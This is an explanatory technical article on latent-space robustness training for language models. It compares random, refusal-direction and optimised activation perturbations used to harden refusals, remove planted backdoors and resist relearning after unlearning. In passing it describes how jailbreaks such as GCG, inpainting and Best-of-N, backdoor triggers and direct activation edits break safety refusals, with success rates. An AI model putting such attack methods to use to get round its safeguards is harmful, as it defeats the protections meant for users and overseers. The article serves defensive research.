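# Random, directional and adversarially optimised perturbations in latent-space robustness training

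## What it means to train a model on disturbed activations

Latent-space robustness training is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model (continuing its training on a small dataset chosen for some purpose) while disturbing its internal computation. Between taking in a prompt and producing a word, a model computes many long vectors of numbers, called hidden activations, and the space of these vectors is its latent space. The developer alters some of the activations, lets the model finish its computation from the altered values, and adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the right answer. Developers have used this training to make models keep to their refusals under pressure, to remove hidden behaviour planted during training, and to stop models from recovering knowledge they were supposed to lose.

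The methods differ mainly in how the developer picks the disturbance, which can be random noise, a shift along a direction already known to matter, or the most damaging change an optimiser can find. Attackers seldom alter activations directly, and instead send text or fine-tune the model. Researchers have only partly worked out how closely the disturbance in training should resemble the attack expected in use.

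### The vector that a transformer carries

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. That vector then passes through a stack of layers; Llama-2-7B, a small model that appears in many of the experiments, has 32. Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between token positions, so that the vector for the last word of a request can come to reflect the words before it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, then processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. In the notation of He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$ is

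$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l},$$

where $a$ is the attention update and $m$ the MLP update. This running vector is the residual stream, a term that comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer the model normalises the vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out.

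Elhage and colleagues point out that because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, information stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. If a developer adds a vector $\delta$ to the stream at layer 8, layer 9 and the layers after it take their input from a stream that contains $\delta$. Attention also carries the effects to later tokens, so this one addition can change the whole answer.

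### The general objective

Suppose the developer cuts the model in two at the chosen layer. The lower part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into activations, and the upper part, $g$, turns activations into an output. An undisturbed model computes $g(f(x))$. With $y$ as the desired answer and $\mathcal{L}$ as a loss that is large when the model gives $y$ a low probability, training on disturbed activations means solving

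$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big], \qquad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights of both parts, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the maximum size of $\delta$. Each training step runs the prompt through $f$, adds $\delta$, runs the result through $g$, measures the loss and updates $\theta$. The developer then discards $\delta$. The deployed model runs with the updated weights and no perturbation.

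In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb activations only at the prompt positions. They found that perturbing four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own budget, usually worked better than perturbing one. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical configuration, with perturbations of Euclidean norm below 6.0 at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Developers also need a second loss term on ordinary data, because a model can satisfy the objective above by refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues either mix in training on harmless conversations or penalise the model for drifting from its original predictions on them.

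In an early proposal, *Latent Adversarial Training*, Adam Jermyn (2022) imagined an adversary, the Surgeon, that edits a model's activations during training. The Surgeon's edits need a budget. If the goal is a model that never outputs the word "kill", an unrestricted Surgeon can always win by pushing the final layer's activations towards that word, and the model has no way to improve. Choosing the size of the budget is still largely trial and error. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, found it hard to interpret what a given size means or to choose one on principle. Measuring size relative to each neuron's usual range made no clear difference.

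### Three ways to choose the perturbation

The running example comes from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024). A user writes "Tell me how to make a bomb." The desired answer $y$ is a refusal, and the undesired answer $\tilde{y}$ begins "Sure, here's how to make a bomb". A chat model with ordinary safety training already refuses this request, so without a perturbation the loss is close to zero and training on the example barely changes the model.

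Random perturbations take the least compute to produce. The developer draws each entry of $\delta$ from a normal distribution, scales the vector, adds it to the activations of the bomb request and trains the model to refuse anyway. This isotropic noise has the same expected size in every direction, and training minimises the average loss over many draws. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, train this way at the layers where they had found refusals most fragile. They give the noise the same mean and standard deviation as the entries of the activation, which makes it exactly as long as the activation. This is a large disturbance, although they describe the shifts as minor.

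A directional perturbation uses what researchers already know about the model. Yu and colleagues use the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. They replace the bomb request's component along that direction with its average value on harmless requests, so that in this one respect the activations look like those for "Tell me how to make a cake." They then train the model to refuse anyway. Replacing the component amounts to adding a $\delta$ that can be computed without a search. A developer with several relevant directions can let $\delta$ vary within the small subspace they span, which makes it a low-rank perturbation.

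In the remaining family the developer searches for a new $\delta$ for every example, taking gradient steps that make the model fail while staying inside the budget. Fine-tuning against these optimised latent attacks is latent adversarial training (LAT), and its objective has an inner maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

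As written, the attack is untargeted. It lowers the probability of the refusal, and the model may then produce bomb instructions or gibberish. A targeted attack instead raises the probability of $\tilde{y}$, the compliant answer. The undesired answer does not have to be dangerous text. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), for example, the attack pushes the model towards agreeing with undesirable statements from a personality questionnaire.

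Gu and colleagues used perturbations to attack models instead of to train them, and the results show how much the search adds over random noise. On the safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, random noise at the most vulnerable layer broke the refusal for 41% of harmful requests, and a perturbation from a single gradient computation did so for 82%. On the base version, which has had no safety training, noise did slightly better, at 69% against 64%.

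### Jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its training taught it to refuse. *MixAT* (2025) distinguishes jailbreaks that reword the whole request from those that change particular tokens, typically by appending a computed string. Defenders have lists of harmful requests and can easily generate a refusal and a compliant answer for each. Sheshadri and colleagues train on these triples. But defenders don't know how an attacker will disguise the next request.

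The defender knows less about a backdoor, which is hidden bad behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the input. Sheshadri and colleagues worked with five models in which other researchers had planted trigger keywords such as "SpyL4bb". When the keyword is in the prompt, the model also helps with harmful requests. A defender who doesn't know the keyword can't write a training example that shows the failure, but may still have a rough idea of the response, in this case harmful text in general, and can aim targeted attacks at that. Casper and colleagues assumed the defender knew even less. Their keywords triggered nonsense strings, and their untargeted attacks used neither the keywords nor the strings.

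The goal of unlearning is to remove knowledge from a model, rather than only train it to refuse. The model should no longer know how to make a bomb, for example, but should keep its other knowledge of chemistry. The defender has a forget set of documents to remove and a retain set of documents whose content should survive. The defender therefore knows in detail what the model should lose, but not how someone might try to recover it. An attacker may ask in another language, or may fine-tune the model on a little of the lost material, which is called relearning. Sheshadri and colleagues trained unlearned models repeatedly on the same two examples from the forget set, for at most 20 iterations. When the unlearning had not used latent perturbations, this closed an average of 74.7% of the performance gap between the unlearned and original models.

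### Why disturb activations and not text

Developers also train on actual jailbreak prompts, but these are harder to search for because text is discrete. A gradient shows how to adjust a vector slightly, but there is no word one per cent of the way from "bomb" to "cake". A search for the worst string to append has to choose among whole tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. The standard search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for one attack, according to Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. They perturbed the token embeddings instead, with ten gradient steps per example. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG strings, required 299 times as much computation. Their models also became more robust to attacks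 made of real text, which was the aim but had been far from certain beforehand. Searching for perturbations can still take up much of the computation in training. In LAT, an inner search of only eight steps accounts for about two-thirds of it, as estimated by He and colleagues.

Text search cannot realistically find some failures. Jermyn gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Finding that input means solving the problem, but the solution presumably triggers the misbehaviour through some activation inside the model, which the Surgeon can change directly. A secret keyword poses a milder version of the same difficulty. One reader of the proposal pointed out that if the activation is huge when the solution is present and tiny otherwise, a Surgeon limited to small edits cannot move it far enough, and finding a set of small earlier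 edits that add up to the same effect might be as hard as the cryptographic problem. The limit on edit size gives the model a chance to learn, but it can also prevent training from exposing the behaviour it is meant to expose.

### The stand-in and the threat

Casper and colleagues say that the threat they are concerned with is not an attacker who has access to the latent space. But anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware can edit its activations, as in the attack that Gu and colleagues describe. In that setting, the training perturbation $\delta$ and the threat can be the same. Otherwise, $\delta$ stands in for something other than a direct attack on the activations.

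A jailbreak replaces the prompt $x$ with another prompt $x'$. At the position where the model starts its answer, this moves the activations from $f(x)$ to $f(x')$, a shift that $\delta$ could in principle reproduce. A backdoor trigger works in the same way. Relearning fits this description less well, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The same prompt then produces new activations, but $g$ changes along with $f$, and a shift added at one layer captures only the changes below that layer.

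Robustness to $\delta$ would be certain to carry over to real attacks if the training perturbations included every shift those attacks cause, but no method guarantees this. Casper and colleagues note that some latent states cannot arise from any real input, so part of the training effort goes into shifts that no text can produce. A real attack may also cause a shift that is larger than the perturbation budget or in a direction that training never used.

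Some jailbreaks shift a model's activations in much the same way as a perturbation against the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues measured the average shift that successful attacks by four methods caused in three models. It pointed against the refusal direction far more than chance would explain, and when they reset the activations along that direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost always failed. However, these models had not been trained to withstand perturbations along the refusal direction, and attacks on a model that has been may change its activations in other ways.

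*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resemblance can fail badly. On 100 harmful behaviours, LAT reduced the attack success rate of GCG against Llama3-8B from 39% to 9%, but reduced that of an attack called inpainting only from 98% to 94%. Inpainting starts from a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write a natural-sounding prompt likely to come before it. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to the choice of $x$ rather than $\delta$, because the training perturbations surround a fixed set of prompts and a natural rewording can land far from all of them. When the model was trained on inpainted prompts without perturbations, inpainting succeeded 23% of the time, but Best-of-N, which keeps trying random variations of a prompt, succeeded 88% of the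 time. Adding optimised perturbations to the token embeddings of the inpainted prompts changed these rates to 32% and zero.

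## What each kind of perturbation penalises

A training perturbation affects the weights only through the extra loss it causes. When the perturbation is small, a Taylor expansion approximates that extra loss from the slope and curvature of the loss at the unperturbed activation. In this approximation, random noise penalises average curvature, while an optimised attack penalises sensitivity in the single most sensitive direction. These can differ greatly in a space with thousands of dimensions.

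### Expanding the loss

Fix a prompt and its desired answer, and let $\ell(\delta)$ be the loss when the developer adds $\delta$ to the activation at one layer and one token position. To second order,

$$\ell(\delta)\approx \ell(0)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta .$$

The gradient $g$ is a vector of $d$ slopes, where $d$ is the dimension of the activation. The Hessian $H$ is the $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives. The curvature of the loss along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top Hu$. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along $d$ perpendicular directions. Their sum is the trace, $\operatorname{tr}H$, and the largest is $\lambda_{\max}$.

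Take isotropic noise with root-mean-square norm $\epsilon$. Its mean is zero, so the term $g^\top\delta$ averages out: a step up the slope is as likely as the same step down. Its covariance matrix is $(\epsilon^2/d)I$, because $d$ equal variances have to add up to $\epsilon^2$. Since $\delta^\top H\delta=\operatorname{tr}(H\delta\delta^\top)$, the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta)]-\ell(0)\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big(H\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]\big)=\frac{\epsilon^2}{2d}\operatorname{tr}H .$$

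*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression, written as $(\mu/2)\operatorname{tr}H$, where $\mu$ is the variance of each noise entry. It assumes that the noise is small and that the loss is locally convex, so $H$ has no negative eigenvalues. Without convexity, negative curvature in some directions can cancel positive curvature in others, and noise may lower the average loss. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) uses the Gauss-Newton approximation, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and moves the curvature of the network into a remainder. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this approximate $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, and its trace measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the activation.

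Now confine the noise to a subspace of $k$ dimensions. Let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis for it, and set $\delta=Uz$, where $z$ is random with covariance $(\epsilon^2/k)I$. The same steps give

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2k}\operatorname{tr}(U^\top HU),$$

which is the average curvature over $k$ directions instead of $d$. If the developer draws the subspace at random, the expected penalty is the same as for isotropic noise, so any gain has to come from choosing $U$ well. The formula also assumes that $\delta$ points each way along a direction equally often. The refusal-direction method of Yu and colleagues doesn't do that, because it moves harmful requests towards the harmless side. For a fixed shift of length $\epsilon$ along $u$, the slope stays in the penalty, which becomes $\epsilon\, g^\top u+(\epsilon^2/2)\,u^\top Hu$.

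The slope usually accounts for most of the loss increase under an optimised attack. The largest value of $g^\top\delta$ within the budget is $\epsilon\|g\|$, which the attack reaches by pointing along $g$. A single draw of isotropic noise changes the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|/\sqrt d$, up or down, and these changes cancel over many draws. The worst-case penalty therefore shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$ and the noise penalty in proportion to $\epsilon^2$, so the ratio of the first to the second grows as the budget shrinks.

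Where the gradient is zero, the best attack lies along the eigenvector of the Hessian $H$ with the largest eigenvalue, and the penalty is $(\epsilon^2/2)\lambda_{\max}$, provided $\lambda_{\max}$ is positive. This applies to every example under a common training objective, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a classifier's predictions with and without the perturbation, because the divergence has its minimum of zero at $\delta=0$. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) penalise this divergence in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. They find the top eigenvector by power iteration, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $H$; a single multiplication was enough for good results. With no multiplications, the method reduces to training on random perturbations, which penalises the sum of the eigenvalues.

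Suppose $H$ has one eigenvalue of 10 and 4,095 eigenvalues of 0.01. The trace is about 51, of which the small eigenvalues contribute about 41. Training on noise could remove four-fifths of the penalty by flattening those 4,095 directions, while leaving the direction with eigenvalue 10 unchanged. An optimised attack would perturb the latent along that direction, so training against it would flatten that direction first, and then whichever direction had the largest eigenvalue.

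### A worked example

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B have a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and latent adversarial training typically uses a perturbation budget of 6. Suppose the model complies with a request for bomb instructions once its activation has moved far enough along a harmful direction $u$. Whether it complies then depends less on the length of the perturbation $\delta$ than on the component of $\delta$ along $u$.

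Isotropic noise of norm 6 spreads its squared length of 36 evenly over 4,096 directions, so its typical (root-mean-square) component along $u$ is $6/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.09. If the noise is confined to a 16-dimensional subspace that contains $u$, the typical component is $6/\sqrt{16}=1.5$. An optimised attack can put all 6 along $u$. The last column below gives the average extra loss if the slope is zero and $u$ is the only curved direction, with curvature $\lambda$.

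| Perturbation of norm 6 | Typical component along $u$ | Norm needed for a component of 6 | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | 0.09 | 384 | $0.004\lambda$ |
| Noise in a 16-dimensional subspace containing $u$ | 1.5 | 24 | $1.1\lambda$ |
| Optimised attack | 6 | 6 | $18\lambda$ |

Training on more noise does not close the gap, because a component of 1.5 is 16 standard deviations from the mean for isotropic noise and in practice never occurs. Gu and colleagues use noise as long as the activation, but even then the typical component along $u$ is only 1/64 of that length. The gap is smaller if many directions are harmful. With 100 perpendicular harmful directions, isotropic noise of norm 6 would typically have a combined component of 0.94 along them. Certified smoothing uses noise to provide a guarantee against every perturbation below a certain norm, but it requires the deployed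 model to take a vote over many noisy runs.

### Between random and worst-case noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked the reverse question: how long must a perturbation be before a classifier changes its answer? Let $r^*$ be the shortest perturbation that changes the label of a given input. In between this worst case and a purely random direction, they defined semi-random noise. They draw a random subspace of $m$ dimensions and then search it for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. They proved that the length needed is about

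$$\sqrt{d/m}\;\|r^*\| .$$

In the simplest case, the boundary between two labels is flat, and only movement perpendicular to it brings the input closer. A random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional latent space contains on average a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of the perpendicular vector. To reach the boundary, a perturbation confined to that subspace therefore has to be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest perturbation overall. This factor is $\sqrt d$ for a single random direction ($m=1$) and falls to 1 when the search covers the whole space ($m=d$).

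For curved boundaries, the result holds up to constant factors if the boundary bends little enough over the distance $\|r^*\|$. The permitted curvature is proportional to $m/d$, so the condition is strictest for purely random noise. Fawzi and colleagues checked the law on image classifiers, including the large VGG-19 network, using 1,000 random test images for each. The average length needed was always within 10% of the prediction, down to subspaces with one-hundredth of the full dimension. In the smallest of these subspaces, the perturbation is 10 times as long as the worst case, which on a large image may still be too faint to notice. An attacker can therefore often succeed by searching only 1% of the dimensions, chosen at random.

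The law also helps separate the benefit of searching from the benefit of knowing where to search. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, an attack optimised within a random 16-dimensional subspace can reach a component of only $6\sqrt{16/4096}$, or about 0.38, along $u$. Unoptimised noise in a 16-dimensional subspace that contains $u$ typically has a component of 1.5. The optimised attack would need a random subspace of 256 dimensions to match that. A developer who has correctly identified a small harmful subspace can therefore get much of the benefit without an inner search. If the identified subspace is orthogonal to $u$, noise inside it has no component along $u$ at any norm.

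### An uneven space

So far the budget has been a sphere, with the same limit in every direction, but a model's activations vary far more along some directions than others. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the similarity between activations in several transformers. In the final layer of XLNet, one of these models, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about $-0.08$ with a standard deviation of 0.77. A shift of 6 is about 3% of the first coordinate's average, but nearly eight standard deviations for the others.

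Activation sizes vary widely among newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variance) account for 50–90% of the variance in those layers, whereas models whose values grow gradually need hundreds of components. Because transformers commonly normalise the residual stream before each attention block and MLP, the same $\delta$ has less effect when added to a longer vector, so a budget of 6 can be severe in one model and trivial in another.

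One remedy is to measure a perturbation against the usual spread of the activations. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, estimated on ordinary text, the whitened constraint is

$$\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\le\epsilon^2 .$$

The permitted region is now an ellipsoid. The attack can move up to $\epsilon s$ along a principal component with standard deviation $s$, so $\epsilon$ is measured in standard deviations. With $\epsilon=1$, the limit is 10 units along a component with a standard deviation of 10, and 0.1 units along one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The worst-case penalty changes from $\epsilon\|g\|$ to $\epsilon\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g}$, which gives more weight to slopes in directions where activations vary a lot. Noise with the same shape and covariance $(\epsilon^2/d)\Sigma$ has an average penalty of $(\epsilon^2/2d)\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$.

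Sheshadri and colleagues call the spherical budget "arguably unnatural" for latent space, and they tried a whitened budget in an unlearning experiment. Casper and colleagues tried per-neuron scaling, which is in effect a simpler form of whitening that ignores correlations between neurons.

Whitening makes training on activations that no text could produce less likely. However, $\Sigma$ describes typical activations, and the behaviour a developer fears may involve atypical ones. A backdoor trigger that never occurs in ordinary text might shift the activations along a direction that has almost no variance on that text. A whitened budget would then nearly rule out the shift that training is supposed to include, whereas a spherical budget would allow it. The developer also has to estimate $\Sigma$, and with fewer sample activations than dimensions the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the developer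 must add a small constant to its diagonal or use only the leading components.

### Independent noise against a shared drift

In *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026) tested both random noise and movement along one shared direction. They trained small language models with about 27.5 million parameters and 384-dimensional embeddings, then perturbed the token embeddings at test time. In the first test, they added independent Gaussian noise to every token, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry. In the second, which they call drift, they drew one random unit vector $v$ and shifted each token by $\sigma a_t v$, with $a_t$ drawn separately for each token from a standard normal distribution. They measured how much each perturbation multiplied the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens its prediction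 is spread across.

Their noise levels run from 0.05 to 0.25 and their drift levels from 1.5 to 6, but as they note, these numbers are not comparable. Independent noise has a norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{384}$ per token, so its levels correspond to norms of 0.98 to 4.9. Drift has a root-mean-square norm of $\sigma$. The two ranges of norms therefore overlap, and the two perturbations can be compared fairly at a norm of about 3. On Wikipedia text, noise at that norm multiplied the ordinary model's perplexity by 525 and drift multiplied it by 202. On a collection of simple books, the factors were 338 and 128.

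This result does not show that isotropic noise is more dangerous than directional perturbations, because the direction $v$ was random and had no connection with any behaviour. Averaged over the choice of $v$, drift has the same covariance as noise of equal norm, and since the $a_t$ are independent, the terms that link different tokens also average to zero. The second-order expansion therefore predicts the same average increase in loss for both, so the measured difference must come from higher-order effects. The perturbations were large enough for these to matter, since the noisy model's perplexity on the Wikipedia text was about 8,200, roughly what it would get by guessing uniformly among the 8,192 tokens in its vocabulary. Part of the difference probably arises because drift perturbs some tokens much less than others. The factor $a_t$ is below one half in size for 38% of them, whereas independent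 noise gives every token nearly the same norm.

The experiment also does not show how well training on noise works, because Agarwal and colleagues did not train on either perturbation. They compared ordinary training with training that adds a penalty for unstable attention patterns. At a norm of about 3, the penalty lowered the Wikipedia factors from 525 to 181 for noise and from 202 to 136 for drift.

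### Where the expansion fails

The formulas can also be misleading when the budget is modest. In a safety-trained model, the cross-entropy loss on the bomb request is close to zero and almost flat. Its gradient with respect to the activation is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the desired answer, which is close to zero, and its Hessian is also close to zero. The expansion therefore predicts almost no penalty for any small perturbation, although a somewhat larger one may turn the refusal into compliance. A targeted attack instead minimises $-\log P(\tilde y)$, where $\tilde y$ is the compliant answer. This loss is steep when the model assigns $\tilde y$ a very low probability, so the attack has a larger gradient to follow.

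Flat regions are already common inside language models. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that small perturbations of ordinary activations have little effect on later layers, forming what are called activation plateaus. The plateaus are more pronounced when the effect is measured further from the perturbed layer, and models are more sensitive to perturbations in some directions than in others. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions rises roughly like a step as the perturbation grows. This happens even when the perturbation is applied at the last layer, just before the model converts its activations into token scores.

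Doubling $\epsilon$ quadruples a quadratic penalty, but if the loss is flat near the activation and then rises sharply, doubling $\epsilon$ may change nothing or may push the activation past the edge of the flat region. A developer who trains with an $\epsilon$ too small to reach that edge gets very little signal from any kind of perturbation, and cannot tell from the curvature at $\delta=0$ how far away the edge is. An optimiser that takes several gradient steps can raise the loss by more than the first-order estimate $\epsilon\|g\|$, because it recomputes the gradient as the activation moves.

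### Equal norm and equal effect

A perfectly optimised attack is, by definition, at least as damaging as any other perturbation of the same norm. If it breaks more refusals than noise of that norm, the size of the gap shows how concentrated the model's sensitivity is. But the gap is weak evidence that optimised attacks make better training perturbations, because the noise may have been too weak to teach the model anything.

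An alternative is to lengthen the noise until it raises the loss as much as the attack does. In the quadratic case with zero slope, this requires

$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{noise}}}{\epsilon_{\text{attack}}}=\sqrt{\frac{d\,\lambda_{\max}}{\operatorname{tr}H}} .$$

The ratio is 1 if all directions are equally curved and $\sqrt d$ if only one is curved. With one eigenvalue of 10 and 4,095 of 0.01, it is about 28, so noise would need a norm of 170 to match an attack of norm 6. The two perturbations would still train different things, because about four-fifths of the extra loss from the noise would come from the low-curvature directions. The expansion is also doubtful at such a norm, and the noise may erase the information in the activation that the model needs to recognise the request.

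Even at equal norm, a comparison depends on how the budget is set across layers and on what the perturbation does to the original activation. With a separate budget of $\epsilon$ for each of four layers, as in the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, an attack can have a combined norm of $2\epsilon$. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) compares moving an activation towards another activation with moving it along the difference between two unrelated ones. Moving towards another activation changes the model's output more, but it also subtracts part of the original, so the paper considers it an unfair baseline for directions that leave the original in place. The same caution applies to comparing noise with a method that removes a component, such as refusal.

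A third option is to tune each method separately and compare the best results. Miyato and colleagues did this on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, using held-out data for tuning. The test error was 1.11% without perturbations, 0.84% with random ones and 0.64% with optimised ones. Weak noise cannot explain the gap between random and optimised perturbations, since tuning would have corrected for it. However, they perturbed input images rather than hidden activations and measured errors on unperturbed images, so the result concerns ordinary accuracy more than resistance to attack.

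## Training with random noise

Training on random noise requires no inner search and no knowledge of which directions matter, so a step takes little more compute than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. For each example, the developer draws a vector $z$ of independent standard normal entries, rescales it to get $\delta$, and trains the model to give its original good answer with $\delta$ added at the chosen layer. For a harmful request, that answer can be the undisturbed model's refusal. The developer must still choose the size of the noise, where to add it and how often to draw it. Much of the evidence on those choices comes from work unrelated to attacks.

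### Noise on the embeddings

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added noise to the token embeddings while fine-tuning models to follow instructions. It drew each entry of the noise uniformly between $-1$ and $1$ and multiplied it by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$, where $L$ is the number of tokens and $d$ the embedding dimension. This scaling gives the noise over the whole sequence a norm of about $\alpha/\sqrt3$, however long the sequence is. With $\alpha=5$ and 512 tokens, the norm is about 2.9 for the sequence and 0.13 per token.

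When LLaMA-2-7B was fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset without noise, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 29.8% of the time. With noise, this rose to 64.7%. The answers also became almost three times as long, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. But in a separate test on LLaMA-1, asking the model for longer answers produced only about half of the gain that noise did. Jain and colleagues suspect that noise stops the model from memorising the exact wording of a small dataset, though they say they have no conclusive explanation.

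Jain and colleagues also compared noise with FreeLB, an older method that optimises the embedding perturbation by gradient steps. On another dataset, LLaMA-1-7B had a win rate of 62.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with noise. Searching for the worst perturbation is therefore not always worth the extra computation, at least when the goal is better answers. The result is weak evidence about safety, because they did not rigorously test refusals or toxicity. Their noise was also very weak. In a sample of 5,200 training examples, noise at the strengths they trained with never moved a token closer to another token's embedding than to its own, whereas a jailbreak replaces or adds whole tokens.

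### Size, layer and fresh draws

Noise with the same standard deviation can affect some models much more than others. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, added noise to the attention and MLP outputs at every layer and looked for the level at which models began to fail simple comprehension questions. Mistral-Small-24B tolerated a standard deviation of 0.004 per entry and Seed-OSS-36B tolerated 0.27, almost 70 times as much. Gu and colleagues also found that standard normal noise without rescaling raised the average perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers from about 890 to more than 620,000, but raised the perplexity of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's answers only from 4.0 to 6.5.

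Most methods therefore make the noise depend on the activation. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoiseFiT, which scales the noise by the median absolute deviation of the activation's entries. NoiseFiT adds less noise to entries far from the median, and more noise overall when the model's next-token prediction is less certain. If the entries far from the median are also the ones that vary most, giving them less noise is roughly the reverse of whitening, which would perturb them most.

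Researchers have no settled rule for choosing which layers to add noise to. Khadangi and colleagues ranked layers by how large their activations are relative to the change that noise causes there, then trained with noise in the most stable or the least stable ones. Mistral-7B scored highest on a set of hard reasoning tasks with noise in its three least stable layers (45.8, against 44.3 without noise), while a one-billion-parameter Llama did best at mathematics with noise in its most stable layers. These gains are small and were picked from many configurations, so they are weak evidence for choosing either the most or the least stable layers.

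Drawing fresh noise matters more in principle, because a developer who reuses one random vector is training on a directional perturbation, and the model can learn to subtract that vector. With fresh draws, the slope term in the expansion averages out and only the curvature term remains. NoiseFiT runs each example twice with independent noise and penalises the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, in addition to its loss on the correct answer.

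Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, let the model learn the size of the noise at each layer, and their case bears directly on whether training noise should resemble the disturbance expected in use. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's answers quickly and another computes the weight updates. Even with identical weights the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer, and the discrepancy can destabilise training. Ye and colleagues model it as a small zero-mean disturbance $\zeta$ of the hidden states, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ during the updates to cover it. For one noisy layer they bound the KL divergence between the noisy training model and the model that generates the answers by

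$$-\ln a+\frac{C\,d\,\mathbb{E}\|\zeta\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $a\le 1$ falls as the noise distorts the model's predictions. More noise shrinks the second term but increases the first.

On five mathematics benchmarks where the model could run Python code, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 50.5% with noise at all 28 layers, 48.3% to 48.7% with noise in only five or six layers, and 46.7% with the corresponding method without noise. Isotropic noise fits this problem well because the disturbance is small and nobody chooses its direction, whereas an attacker chooses a prompt for its effect on the model.

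### Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training

Gu and colleagues' Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT) is the most direct test of noise training for safety. Despite the name, its perturbations are random. They added noise at each layer of eight models while the models answered 100 harmful requests, and collected the 4,862 cases in which a safe answer became unsafe, along with the layer at which the noise caused the change. They trained on 60% of these cases and tested on the rest.

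For an activation $h$ whose $d$ entries have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the perturbation is

$$\delta=m\mathbf 1+s\,\frac{z-\bar z\mathbf 1}{\operatorname{sd}(z)},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones and $\bar z$ is the mean of $z$. This is the rescaling that makes the noise as long as the activation. If $m$ is close to zero, the two vectors are almost perpendicular and their sum is about $\sqrt2$ times as long as $h$. When the next attention block or MLP normalises its input, the original content shrinks to about 71% of its usual strength. This may be part of the reason why noise breaks so many refusals even though it has almost no component along any particular harmful direction: it also dilutes whatever signal the later layers use to recognise a harmful request.

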